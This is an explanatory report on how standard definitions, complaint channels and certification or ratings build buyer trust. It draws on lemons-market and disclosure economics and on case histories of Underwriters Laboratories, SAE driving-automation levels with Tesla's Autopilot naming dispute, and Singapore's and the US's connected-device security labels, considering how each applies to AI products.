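# Standards, complaint systems and independent ratings: how other industries earn public trust, and whether it works for AI

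## Why buyers cannot judge a new technology, and what theory says about the remedies

Economists use the term "quality assurance" for arrangements that let people buy products they cannot test themselves. Guarantees, brand names and professional licences are old examples. For new technologies that are hard to inspect, three others come up often: agreed definitions of product terms, channels for complaints and reports of failures, and certificates or ratings from outsiders. Sellers of food, medicine, electrical goods and bonds have worked under some mixture of these for decades, and governments and companies now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI). For example, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, argued in *Market Development* (2024) that grades or certificates could help a market for trustworthy AI to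 form, and cited Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient products, as a precedent.

A used car shows why buyers need help judging quality. They can see the paint and mileage before they pay, and they learn the fuel consumption in the first few weeks. But when a garage replaces the brakes, the owner may never learn whether the old ones would have lasted another two years. Economists call these search, experience and credence qualities, respectively. Darby and Karni (1973) added the credence category to an older classification in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

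*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a mechanic can fail a car owner. The mechanic can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment), or do a cheap repair and bill for an expensive one (overcharging). After overtreatment or overcharging, the car runs well, so the owner doesn't notice the problem. The same thing happens in medicine. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

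Many AI products have credence qualities, which buyers struggle to judge even after using the product. An employer who buys a system to sort job applications can see the price and the interface before signing, and finds out within a month whether the system is fast. It is much harder to learn whether the system rejects good applicants, because the employer never sees how they would have done the job. New products are even harder to judge because there are few earlier customers to ask.

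### Trust, trustworthiness and the three remedies

Buyers who cannot judge a product have to trust somebody. *Trust mechanisms and online platforms* (Watt and Wu, 2018) uses a small game to show how this need for trust can block a sale that both sides want. A buyer decides whether to deal, and the seller then decides whether to keep the bargain. Both gain if the seller keeps it, but the seller gains more by breaking it, which leaves the buyer worse off than with no deal. A buyer who expects the seller to break the bargain therefore decides not to deal.

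Trust here means the buyer's willingness to deal, and trustworthiness means whether the product or firm deserves that trust. One can change without the other. Advertising can raise trust in a product that hasn't improved, and a firm can fix a dangerous fault without gaining any trust. Buyers are best served by calibrated trust, which rises and falls with trustworthiness. A label does not produce calibrated trust if it raises trust in good and bad products by the same amount.

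A standard definition is an agreed meaning for a product term, with a test for when sellers may use it. Without one, a seller who calls an AI product "safe" commits to very little. Management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, instead cover how an organisation runs its processes and do not test any product.

A complaint channel lets a person who was harmed or dissatisfied have a case recorded, answered or decided. It may be a company's help desk, a regulator's web form or an ombudsman, an independent body that decides individual complaints against firms outside the courts. An incident report is a record of a failure or near miss, made so that others can learn from it, whether or not anyone complained.

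Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. A rating grades products or firms relative to one another. A certificate does not help a buyer choose between two products that both passed, and a rating may rank ten products without showing that any of them is good enough. The label is the mark or graphic that shows the result to the buyer. A seller's own claim to meet a standard, with no outside check, is a self-declaration, however official the label looks. Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the party that wants the certificate or rating chooses and pays the assessor.

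### A market for lemons, in numbers

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of what happens when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. It describes the market for used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Owners know how their cars run and buyers do not, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars are withdrawn. In this process, which economists call adverse selection, worse sellers crowd into a market or a scheme because buyers cannot tell them from better ones.

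Suppose that buyers value a good product at 100 and a bad one at 40. Sellers of good products will not sell below 80, while sellers of bad ones will take 40 or less. Buyers know what share of all products is good but cannot tell which ones are, so the most they will pay is the average value. If the share of good products is *q*, that average is

100*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40 + 60*q*.

Buyers will pay 80 or more only when *q* is at least two thirds. If half the products are good, buyers will pay 70, and the sellers of good products withdraw. Buyers who realise this will pay only 40 for what remains. Each good product that stays off the market wastes 20, the gap between its value to a buyer and the lowest price its seller would have accepted.

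Akerlof also worked out a version with cars of every grade, in which the market vanishes. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car has a price that would suit both. But at a market price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5 in quality, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, less than the price. At any other price, the cars for sale are also worth less to a buyer, on average, than the price.

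Akerlof pointed out that dishonest sellers do damage beyond the money they cheat out of their customers, because they also drive honest sellers out of business.

Few real markets disappear like this, because sellers find ways to reassure buyers. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. Several of these work less well for credence qualities. A customer can punish a brand only after discovering that the product was bad. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, note that warranties are uncommon for professional services because customers have trouble judging the service even afterwards. An AI vendor can easily guarantee that a system will be available 99% of the time, but guaranteeing that its advice will be sound is much harder.

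How closely AI fits Akerlof's model is an open question, and *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) tests it in a laboratory experiment. One of the model's assumptions is doubtful for AI. Akerlof's car owners know the quality of their cars, but an AI developer may not know how its own system will behave when customers use it.

### What an imperfect certificate can do

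Now add a certificate to the numerical example. Half the products are good, and the assessor passes 95% of the good ones but also lets some bad ones through. How many bad ones turns out to matter a great deal. Out of 1,000 products, 500 are good and 475 of those pass. If 30% of the bad products pass as well, that adds 150, and the share of good products among those with a certificate is, by Bayes' rule,

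475 / (475 + 150) = 0.76.

A certified product is then worth 40 + 60 × 0.76, or about 86, and sellers of good products are willing to sell. If 60% of the bad products pass instead, 300 of them are certified and the share of good products in the certified group falls to 61%. A certified product is worth about 77, and sellers of good products refuse to sell, as they did without a certificate.

| | No certificate | 30% of bad products pass | 60% of bad products pass |
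|---|---|---|---|
| Good products with a certificate | – | 475 | 475 |
| Bad products with a certificate | – | 150 | 300 |
| Share good, among products the buyer considers | 50% | 76% | 61% |
| Most a buyer will pay | 70 | 86 | 77 |
| Will sellers of good products sell? | No | Yes | No |

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) shows that a certificate carries information only if trustworthy sellers obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. A certificate can meet this condition without changing what people buy. Both certificates in the table meet it, but only the stricter one revives the market. In this example, a certificate revives the market only if fewer than 47.5% of bad products pass.

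Even with the stricter certificate, good sellers return only if at least 39% of all products were good to begin with. The result also depends on how many assessors a seller can try. If a bad product has a 30% chance of passing with each assessor, and its maker can try two independent assessors and keep quiet about a failure, it has a 51% chance of passing at least once. If every seller does this, a certified product is worth just under 80 on average and the good sellers leave again, although neither assessor has relaxed its standard.

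So far the certificate has changed what buyers believe, and therefore which products reach the market, but it has not improved any product. For that, sellers must respond to the reward. When products with the stricter certificate sell for 86, turning a bad product into a good one raises its chance of passing from 30% to 95%, which adds about 30 to the seller's average revenue. With a flawless certificate the same improvement would add 60, and with no certificate it would add nothing. Whether sellers make the improvement depends on its cost.

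Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can also do harm by lowering the price buyers will pay for uncertified products. Suppose 70 of the 100 products in a market are good, and buyers will pay 82 for each, at which price everything sells. If a flawless but expensive certificate is introduced and only 20 of the good sellers can afford it, 50 of the 80 uncertified products are good. Buyers will now pay only 77.50 for an uncertified product, which is too little for the 50 good sellers, so they withdraw. An expensive AI certificate could hurt small developers in this way even if their systems were excellent.

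### Voluntary disclosure, and why it stalls

Good sellers lose heavily when buyers cannot recognise them, so they have a strong reason to prove their quality without waiting for a certifier or a law. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that under certain conditions all sellers will reveal their quality, even the bad ones. His example is a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples, whose seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer assumes for the same reason that there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and states the true number.

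The same logic applies in a market with many sellers. The best seller discloses to stand apart from the rest, then the second best has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may hide any of them but not falsify them. The buyer's best policy is to assume the worst about whatever is missing, and the salesman's best response is to hide nothing.

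That policy requires a buyer who can tell that something is missing. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman who shows a furnace buyer a chart of lifetime costs that favours one model. Even if the chart is accurate, the buyer has to wonder about the comparisons the salesman did not make. A table of test scores from an AI developer calls for the same suspicion.

Dranove and Jin list the conditions for full unravelling, and real markets violate most of them. Quality has to lie on a single scale, disclosure has to be free, and buyers have to draw the right conclusion from silence. If disclosure costs money, only sellers above some quality threshold disclose. If buyers are trusting, sellers lose little by staying silent. Patients, for example, may go on believing that their own hospital is above average whether or not it publishes its scores. A whole industry may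 also prefer silence, as cigarette makers did about long-term harm, because even the maker of a less harmful brand loses when buyers learn how harmful cigarettes are in general.

Grossman's argument applies only to claims that somebody can check after the sale, a condition that matters especially for AI. A buyer can check a claim that a box holds ten oranges, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, because nobody has settled what "best" means. Standard definitions help even before any certifier exists, because they turn a boast into a claim that an outsider can check and make it noticeable when a seller doesn't make that claim.

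Sellers also have to know the quality of what they sell. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) builds on an older result by Dye that when some sellers have no information, those with bad news can keep quiet and pass for uninformed. Buyers cannot tell a developer who ran a safety test and kept quiet about a bad result from one who never ran the test. Compulsory disclosure does not fully solve this, because a firm that must publish its test results may test less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that cuts back its studies of side effects.

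### What a certifier chooses to reveal

An outside certifier can solve several of these problems at once, but it may choose not to. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) considers a certifier that has no competitors and cares only about its own income. In the class of markets Lizzeri studied, this certifier reveals only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

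A small example shows how a certifier can charge a high fee while telling buyers nothing. Suppose equal numbers of products are worth 40, 70 and 100 to buyers, and sellers know their own product's quality and will accept any price. The certifier charges 30 and gives the same certificate to everyone who pays. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is one of the worst, worth 40. A certified product sells for the average value, 70, which leaves the seller with 40 after the fee, no worse off than without the certificate. All sellers pay to avoid being taken for the worst, and the certifier earns 30 per product. If it instead revealed exact quality for a single fee, the sellers of the worst products would not pay, and it could earn at most 20 per product, averaged over all products.

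The result is less bleak when sellers can change their quality. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, found that a certifier then does raise quality, though not to the level that fully informed buyers would bring about. Certifiers can also have reasons other than self-interest for giving vague grades. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, compare the voluntary Energy Star, which shows only that an appliance meets a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives exact energy use. A voluntary scheme has to persuade mediocre sellers to join, and exact grades put them off. Asseyer and Weksler argue that a certifier can also charge so much for a very precise assessment that many sellers go without. They note that credit ratings have some twenty steps and about half of US municipal bonds come to market without one, while Energy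 Star covers 96% of the US dishwasher market.

For AI, this means a simple pass mark that nearly every developer seeks could inform buyers better than a detailed score that only confident developers publish. But if the standard is so low that every product already meets it, passing gives buyers no information, like the certificate Lizzeri describes.

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers, the usual remedy for monopoly, can lead to full disclosure. Dranove and Jin report other models in which competition makes things worse, because sellers shop around and show only the most flattering result. Under issuer-pays arrangements, where the seller pays the assessor, the assessor also has a motive to be generous, since a disappointed client can go elsewhere next year. Concern for reputation should restrain this, but buyers can take a long time to tell an honest mistake from a favour, and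 in some models certifiers build a good name and then exploit it. Charging buyers instead removes the need to please sellers, but people who have not paid can often copy those who have, for instance by joining the longest queue outside a restaurant.

### How a lax seal fills up with bad sellers

In the numerical example, every seller applied for the certificate. In practice sellers choose whether to apply, and a lax certificate attracts bad ones. If buyers pay 77 for any product certified by the assessor who passes 60% of bad products, a good seller will not sell at that price and has no reason to apply. A bad seller who passes gets 77 instead of 40, so even with a 40% risk of failing, applying is worth about 22 on average. If the fee is lower than that, only bad sellers apply, and before long every certified product is bad.

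To keep bad sellers out, the certifier has to make it hard for them to pass, through a demanding test or a real prospect of losing the certificate. A high fee would drive away good sellers first. Under the stricter certificate, with its price of 86, applying is worth about 5 to a good seller, who could always keep the product, and about 14 to a bad one, so a fee of 10 would deter only the good sellers.

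Edelman, who also tests the theory on certified websites, offers two explanations for why buyers would go on believing in a seal like this. Some buyers learn slowly and judge the seal by the sellers who held it years ago, so disreputable later members benefit from the reputation of respectable early ones. Other buyers never learn, and if enough of them remain, the seal remains profitable. It then raises trust in the sellers who deserve it least, which is worse for buyers than having no seal.

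### What complaints and incidents add

A certifier tries to judge a product before the buyer commits, whereas a complaint record begins only after something has gone wrong. The delay can be long. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, and one harmed user in 20 complains, the first complaint is likely to arrive only after 200,000 people have used the product.

Complaints also depend on customers noticing the harm. A car owner will complain about the mechanic if the car still does not start, but not if the mechanic sold them an engine they didn't need, because the car runs. Complaint records for credence goods therefore capture undertreatment far better than overtreatment or overcharging, and a low number of complaints about an AI adviser may mean only that its mistakes are hard to notice. Incident reports can fill part of this gap because people other than the victim can file them,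 but someone still has to notice the failure and be willing to report it.

The closest theoretical work concerns customer reviews. Dranove and Jin give several reasons why reviews mislead: customers apply different standards, the most dissatisfied are probably over-represented, some fear retaliation, and some reviewers never bought the product. Complaint counts share at least the first two problems. They also rise with the number of customers and the ease of complaining, so a firm with a good complaint channel can look worse than one that makes complaining difficult.

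Unlike a certificate, though, a complaint channel that can order a refund or a repair creates an event after the sale that rewards or punishes sellers according to their real quality, which is what makes Grossman's sellers tell the truth. It gives the seller a reason to take care beforehand and compensates the person who was harmed. Certificates and complaint channels can also support each other. NTIA quotes BBB National Programs, a US organisation that runs certification schemes, as saying that a complaint process is one of the marks of transparency in an effective scheme.

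### Predictions that evidence can test

The most direct test of a certificate is Edelman's, which compares how trustworthy certified and uncertified sellers are. Certified sellers should be more trustworthy, but they will be less trustworthy if adverse selection has taken hold. If the seal survives because buyers are slow to learn that it is unreliable, that gap should widen as the scheme ages.

Certificates should also matter most where buyers have little other information about sellers. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein and colleagues found that a "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site helped sellers most if they had short records, faced many competitors, and worked in categories where few others held the badge. An unknown AI start-up should therefore gain more from a credible certificate than a famous laboratory does.

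If voluntary disclosure worked as Grossman and Milgrom describe, a law requiring it would change very little. A large response from buyers or sellers would suggest that firms had been hiding something, or that buyers had not drawn the right conclusion from the firms' silence. Once disclosure is required, sellers can be expected to improve whatever the label measures and perhaps neglect what it leaves out. Dranove and Jin warn, for example, that hospitals and doctors may respond to published results by avoiding the sickest patients.

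In theory, assessors should give more favourable results when sellers choose and pay them than when someone else does. Changing who pays should therefore change the pass rate, even if the standard stays the same.

In theory, firms respond to complaints when a bad outcome loses them money or customers, and complaint channels have the least effect on faults that customers cannot see. For every remedy, researchers need to measure trust separately from product quality. If buyers respond as favorably to an undeserved label as to a deserved one, higher sales or better survey answers do not show that a scheme has improved any product.

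## Case histories of shared definitions and safety marks

Fire insurers helped establish a safety mark for electrical goods in the United States that was hard to get for a bad product and that manufacturers had good reason to want. Driver-assistance systems have precise definitions but no accompanying test, and one carmaker sold its system for years under a name that a judge eventually found misleading. Singapore has run a security label for internet-connected household devices since 2020, while a similar American label is not yet in shops.

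### Electrical safety and the fire insurers

Builders preparing for Chicago's 1893 world's fair ran miles of new electrical wiring through halls faced with cheap jute and plaster, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. According to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), the insurers sent to Boston for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for insurers there. Merrill had already urged the Boston insurers to set up a system for testing electrical equipment before sale, but they had turned the idea down. His inspections in Chicago helped persuade the insurers to write the policies, and Underwriters Laboratories grew out of the episode.

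In 1894 Merrill opened a testing laboratory above a Chicago fire station, backed by insurers and some makers of electrical equipment. It later became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL ("underwriter" is another word for an insurer). The laboratory started with $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Its first test report, dated 24 March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it would neither burn nor absorb water. The paper did not burn but did absorb water, so Merrill rejected it as insulation. The next year the laboratory ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

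Single tests soon led to shared definitions. UL published its first list of approved electrical fittings in 1898, according to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, an encyclopedia's history of the company. Its first published standard, in 1903, covered tin-clad fire doors for places such as warehouses, schools and hospitals, according to *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023) by ULSE, the part of UL that now writes standards. In 1906 UL began a label service, which put its mark on individual products that met a standard.

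In these early years insurers paid for much of the testing and used the results themselves, which avoided two of the problems that theory predicts. Insurers lost money if a dangerous product passed, so they had no reason to want a lenient laboratory. They also employed people who could read a test report, so the system worked even if householders had never heard of UL.

Manufacturers sent samples to UL and, in 1916, waited about a month for an answer. Its engineers burned roofing, crashed car bumpers, and heated safes and then dropped them. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurers, reviewed the laboratory's findings and could reject them. For products with a UL label, inspectors also visited the factory to check that the goods on the production line matched the sample.

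About half of the products passed. A manufacturer that failed could look up the standard, change the product and pay for another test, and often a minor change was enough. Merrill recalled that after UL published its first reports on automatic sprinklers, the manufacturers it had criticised came to visit and began making improvements. Merrill was not a neutral witness, but he described the effect a good test should have, which is to make products better, whether or not public trust increases.

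In 1917 UL separated financially from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, and began to fund itself with fees from manufacturers, which made it an issuer-pays assessor. Manufacturers paid whether their products passed or failed, so UL's fee did not depend on the result, though UL still had a reason to keep regular clients happy. *Engineering Progress* presents the change as a step towards independence, because some outsiders suspected UL of serving the insurers' agenda. The insurers also worried about being drawn into lawsuits over test results. UL's business grew from 50 million labels a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

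UL could not force anyone to submit a product, but insurers in effect could, by refusing to cover a building or charging more for it. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes model fire and electrical codes, incorporated UL's findings into its rules. Under a 1914 agreement, UL alone judged whether a device was technically suitable. When cities and states adopted such codes as law, their inspectors could reject equipment that no laboratory had approved. According to ULSE, building codes in nearly every US state now require smoke alarms certified to a UL standard. The Coast Guard approves lifejackets only after tests to UL standards.

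The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, requires employers to use certified equipment for many electrical purposes. It keeps a list of approved laboratories, and UL is now one of several, according to doc.surf's *UL (safety organization)*. A manufacturer can therefore choose its laboratory but often needs certification from one. No general federal law requires the UL mark on household goods, but a firm that skips certification loses much of the market.

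A test can only catch the hazards it is designed to detect. The asbestos paper of 1894 failed because it absorbed water, and nobody was testing for the effects of asbestos on the lungs. *Engineering Progress* acknowledges that UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, and that it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it. The book adds that asbestos saved many lives by preventing fires. Asbestos could have done both, but a buyer who took "approved" to mean "safe" would have missed the danger of inhaling it.

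Most of this history comes from UL's own accounts, which vary in tone. *Our History* says the Chicago fair ran "without a major electrical fire". *Engineering Progress* reports that smaller electrical fires persisted and that a fire in the fair's cold-storage building, which investigators blamed on a badly designed smokestack, killed twelve firemen. The two accounts are compatible, but *Our History* makes the fair sound much safer. *Safety science expands to meet global threats*, which credits UL with essentially creating the field of safety science, appeared in a section of Scientific American that carries sponsored material.

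Scott Gabriel Knowles, a historian outside UL, wrote about the same fire experts in *The Disaster Experts* (2011). UL's authorised history reprints parts of that book and cites Knowles on the importance of the expert councils. Readers who know Knowles's book only through the UL history see just the passages chosen for it.

### Driving automation: definitions without a test

In 2014, SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, published J3016, which classifies features such as cruise control and automatic motorway steering by how much of the driving they do. The 2021 edition has six levels, which depend on who controls the car, who watches the road, and who takes over when a feature fails or reaches its limits.

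| Level and name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over in trouble | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System handles one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person who must respond when the system asks | Limited conditions |
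| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a human could reasonably drive |

"Limited conditions" means the conditions the maker designed the feature for, such as motorways in good weather. Emergency braking and lane warnings count as Level 0 because they act only for a moment. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most to drivers. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the person behind the wheel is still driving and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, that person may look away but must take over when the car signals them to.

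The levels classify systems without grading their safety, so a poor Level 4 system could be more dangerous than a good Level 2 one. The manufacturer declares the level itself, based on what it designed the feature to do, in terms that other engineers understand. No laboratory decides the level, and J3016 acknowledges that no set of tests could determine it conclusively.

J3016 also advises against the words "self-driving" and "autonomous", because people use them to mean different things. But it is a recommended practice and has no authority over advertising. Regulators have used its levels in their own rules. California, for example, requires special permits for vehicles at Level 3 and above. A company can therefore have good reason to describe a feature to regulators as Level 2 while advertising it under a name that suggests more automation.

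Brand names were confusing even for modest features. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, counted 20 names for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and 19 for lane-keeping assistance. Later that year AAA, Consumer Reports, the National Safety Council and the market research firm J.D. Power published a shared list of plain names called "Clearing the Confusion". The US Department of Transportation endorsed it in 2020, and SAE later joined the effort. The list uses "active driving assistance" for a system that steers and controls speed together, and includes a reminder that the driver must supervise constantly. But carmakers could keep their brand names, and the groups could not punish those that ignored the list.

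Surveys suggest that the names affect what people expect. In 2018 AAA found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers in 2019. It gave them the names of five Level 2 systems without the brand or any description. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four. Because the drivers were given only the names, the difference is good evidence that the name itself matters.

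The survey is weaker evidence about how people drive, because most respondents did not own the cars. In 2022 the institute published a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a fairly modest name, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. Experience with a system seems to shape trust at least as much as its name does, though the people who choose each brand may also differ.

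California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising over the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability. From May 2021, Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In its defence, Tesla pointed out that it had used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability since 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). It argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and that the case violated its right to free speech.

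An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the judge placed the names in a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV upheld the findings on 16 December 2025 but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

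Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not face a suspension. Tesla complied but also sued, arguing in a complaint dated 13 February and described by EVMagz that the DMV had never proved that consumers were misled. The insurance institute's survey does not settle whether they were, because a buyer who has read the warnings may know more than someone who has heard only the name.

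Eleven years passed between the first use of "Autopilot" and the ruling against it. The SAE levels had been available throughout and the plain-language list for six years, but Tesla gave up the name in California only when it faced losing its licence to sell cars there. Buyers have found it harder to challenge Tesla's claims themselves. A federal appeals court broke up a class action over the company's self-driving claims because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on its website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

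Tesla needs approval from regulators to offer its Full Self-Driving system in Europe. When Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version in April 2026, they said that a car with it "is not self-driving". By October, Tesla's European websites were calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", while the US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

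### Security labels for connected devices

Buyers of a wireless camera or router can judge its picture or speed, but not how easily a stranger could break into it. They may not find out even after an attack, because criminals often use hacked routers to attack other people's systems while the router keeps working normally for its owner. Security is therefore a credence quality. Some buyers would not pay much for it even if they could judge it, because other people suffer the damage.

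Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which gives products a label with one to four asterisks, in October 2020. The government's Cyber Security Agency runs the scheme and drew on a European standard for consumer devices, EN 303 645, for its requirements. According to the agency's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) For Consumers*, one asterisk means the product meets basic requirements, such as a unique default password and software updates, and two mean it meets all the mandatory requirements of international standards. The agency relies on the manufacturer's declaration and supporting evidence for these two levels. For a third asterisk, an approved laboratory analyses the software, and for a fourth, it also tries to break into the product.

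The agency began with routers and smart-home hubs because they are widely used and a break-in can do a lot of damage. It waived application fees for the first year, according to IoT Australia's *Singapore launches security labelling for consumer IoT devices* (2020). The first four labelled products, from three local brands, all had a single asterisk, The Straits Times' *3 Singapore smart home hub, Wi-Fi router brands carry new cyber-security label* (2020) reported. Two years later no product held the Level 3 label, and the Atlantic Council (2022), a US think tank, suggested Singapore could simplify the scheme if nobody wanted that level. It also noted that the success of such labels is notoriously hard to measure.

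A manufacturer that can choose its level will naturally consider the cheap ones first. Singapore dealt with this for routers by making the lowest level compulsory, though other products can still go without a label. Since every router must have at least one asterisk, a single asterisk no longer helps buyers choose between routers, but the rule keeps the least secure ones off the market. The government plans to raise the minimum for home routers to Level 2 by 2027 (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers*, 2026).

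Singapore has also made the label more useful to exporters. Under an agreement with South Korea, a product certified at the middle level of the Korean scheme counts as meeting Singapore's Level 3, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. The Korean scheme requires laboratory tests at every level, so Singapore can accept its results without giving up the outside check.

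The United States announced its version, the Cyber Trust Mark, in July 2023. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, adopted the basic rules in March 2024. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) explains that the programme is voluntary, but firms that take part must meet its requirements before using the mark. The FCC owns the programme, private label administrators are to handle applications, and a network of laboratories is to do the tests. A lead administrator recommends the standards and test methods.

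The FCC's first choice as lead administrator was UL Solutions, the commercial testing company that grew out of Merrill's laboratory. In June 2025 the FCC paused the programme over the company's ties to China, which included a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in China. UL Solutions stepped down that December (Neenan, 2026). In April 2026 the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit that certifies connected devices. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (FCC, 2026) commits no federal money. The label administrators have to share the lead administrator's costs and will presumably pass them on to manufacturers.

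The programme has since picked up speed. On 27 October 2026 the FCC asked for comments on how to run it, and Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, set a goal of getting labels onto products in 2027. But more than three years after the announcement, the security requirements, test methods and public product register remain unsettled, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026).

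| | Singapore's label | US Cyber Trust Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In use since October 2020 | No labelled products yet; goal is 2027 |
| What buyers see | One to four asterisks | One mark, with a QR code for details |
| Who runs it | A government agency | The FCC, through private administrators |
| Who checks the product | Maker declares at Levels 1 and 2; laboratories test at Levels 3 and 4 | Laboratories, by methods still to be settled |
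| Is it compulsory? | For home routers only | No |
| How long it lasts | As long as security updates continue, up to three years | Three years, under the current proposal |

A security certificate goes out of date faster than one for a fire door, because attackers keep finding new methods. The FCC has proposed that manufacturers renew the mark every three years, and it is considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The public has until 23 December 2026 to comment. The FCC has also asked how to handle complaints, products that break the rules and administrators that withdraw (Geller, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, 2026), and it has already had to deal with a withdrawal.

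American manufacturers have less reason to join than router makers in Singapore, who must. The FCC expects the mark to help products sell, but Wiley Rein warns that a firm with the mark could still be sued if its product is hacked, because the FCC declined to give participants legal protection. This risk may keep some good firms out, but it could also make the mark more informative, because a firm that knows its cameras are insecure takes a bigger legal risk by advertising their security than a careful firm does.

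### Limits of the historical evidence

None of these histories has a comparison group. If electrical fires became rarer in the decades after 1894, UL might be the reason, but electricians were also gaining experience and cities were improving their fire services. Isolating the mark's effect would require something like fire records from similar cities that adopted the electrical code in different years. Tesla now sells a similar system under a cautious name in Europe and an ambitious one in the United States, which seems a more promising comparison. But the version that Dutch regulators approved is also more restrictive, so any difference in crash reports could come from the software rather than the name.

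Historians are also more likely to write about marks that lasted. By the end of 2025 the Cyber Trust Mark had lost its lead administrator, and no products carried it. If the FCC had let it lapse, few people would now cite it as a lesson for other industries. An unknown number of earlier schemes must have lapsed and been forgotten, which makes the survivors look more typical than they are. People who expect insurers to do for AI what they did for electricity are relying heavily on one success. Their argument also requires AI insurers to resemble the fire insurers of the 1890s, who paid for the damage when a bad product passed testing and could refuse to cover a building.

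In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, UL (2021) wrote that its usual approach of prescribing detailed requirements is "not practical" for autonomous products. Under UL 4600, its standard for these products, the manufacturer instead provides a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe under stated conditions, and an independent reviewer checks it. UL has since added UL 3115, a document for certifying AI products. A safety case leaves much more to the reviewer's judgement than a test such as timing how long a fire door holds in a furnace, so its value to buyers depends more on who chooses the reviewer and who pays.

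## Field evidence on public grades and ratings

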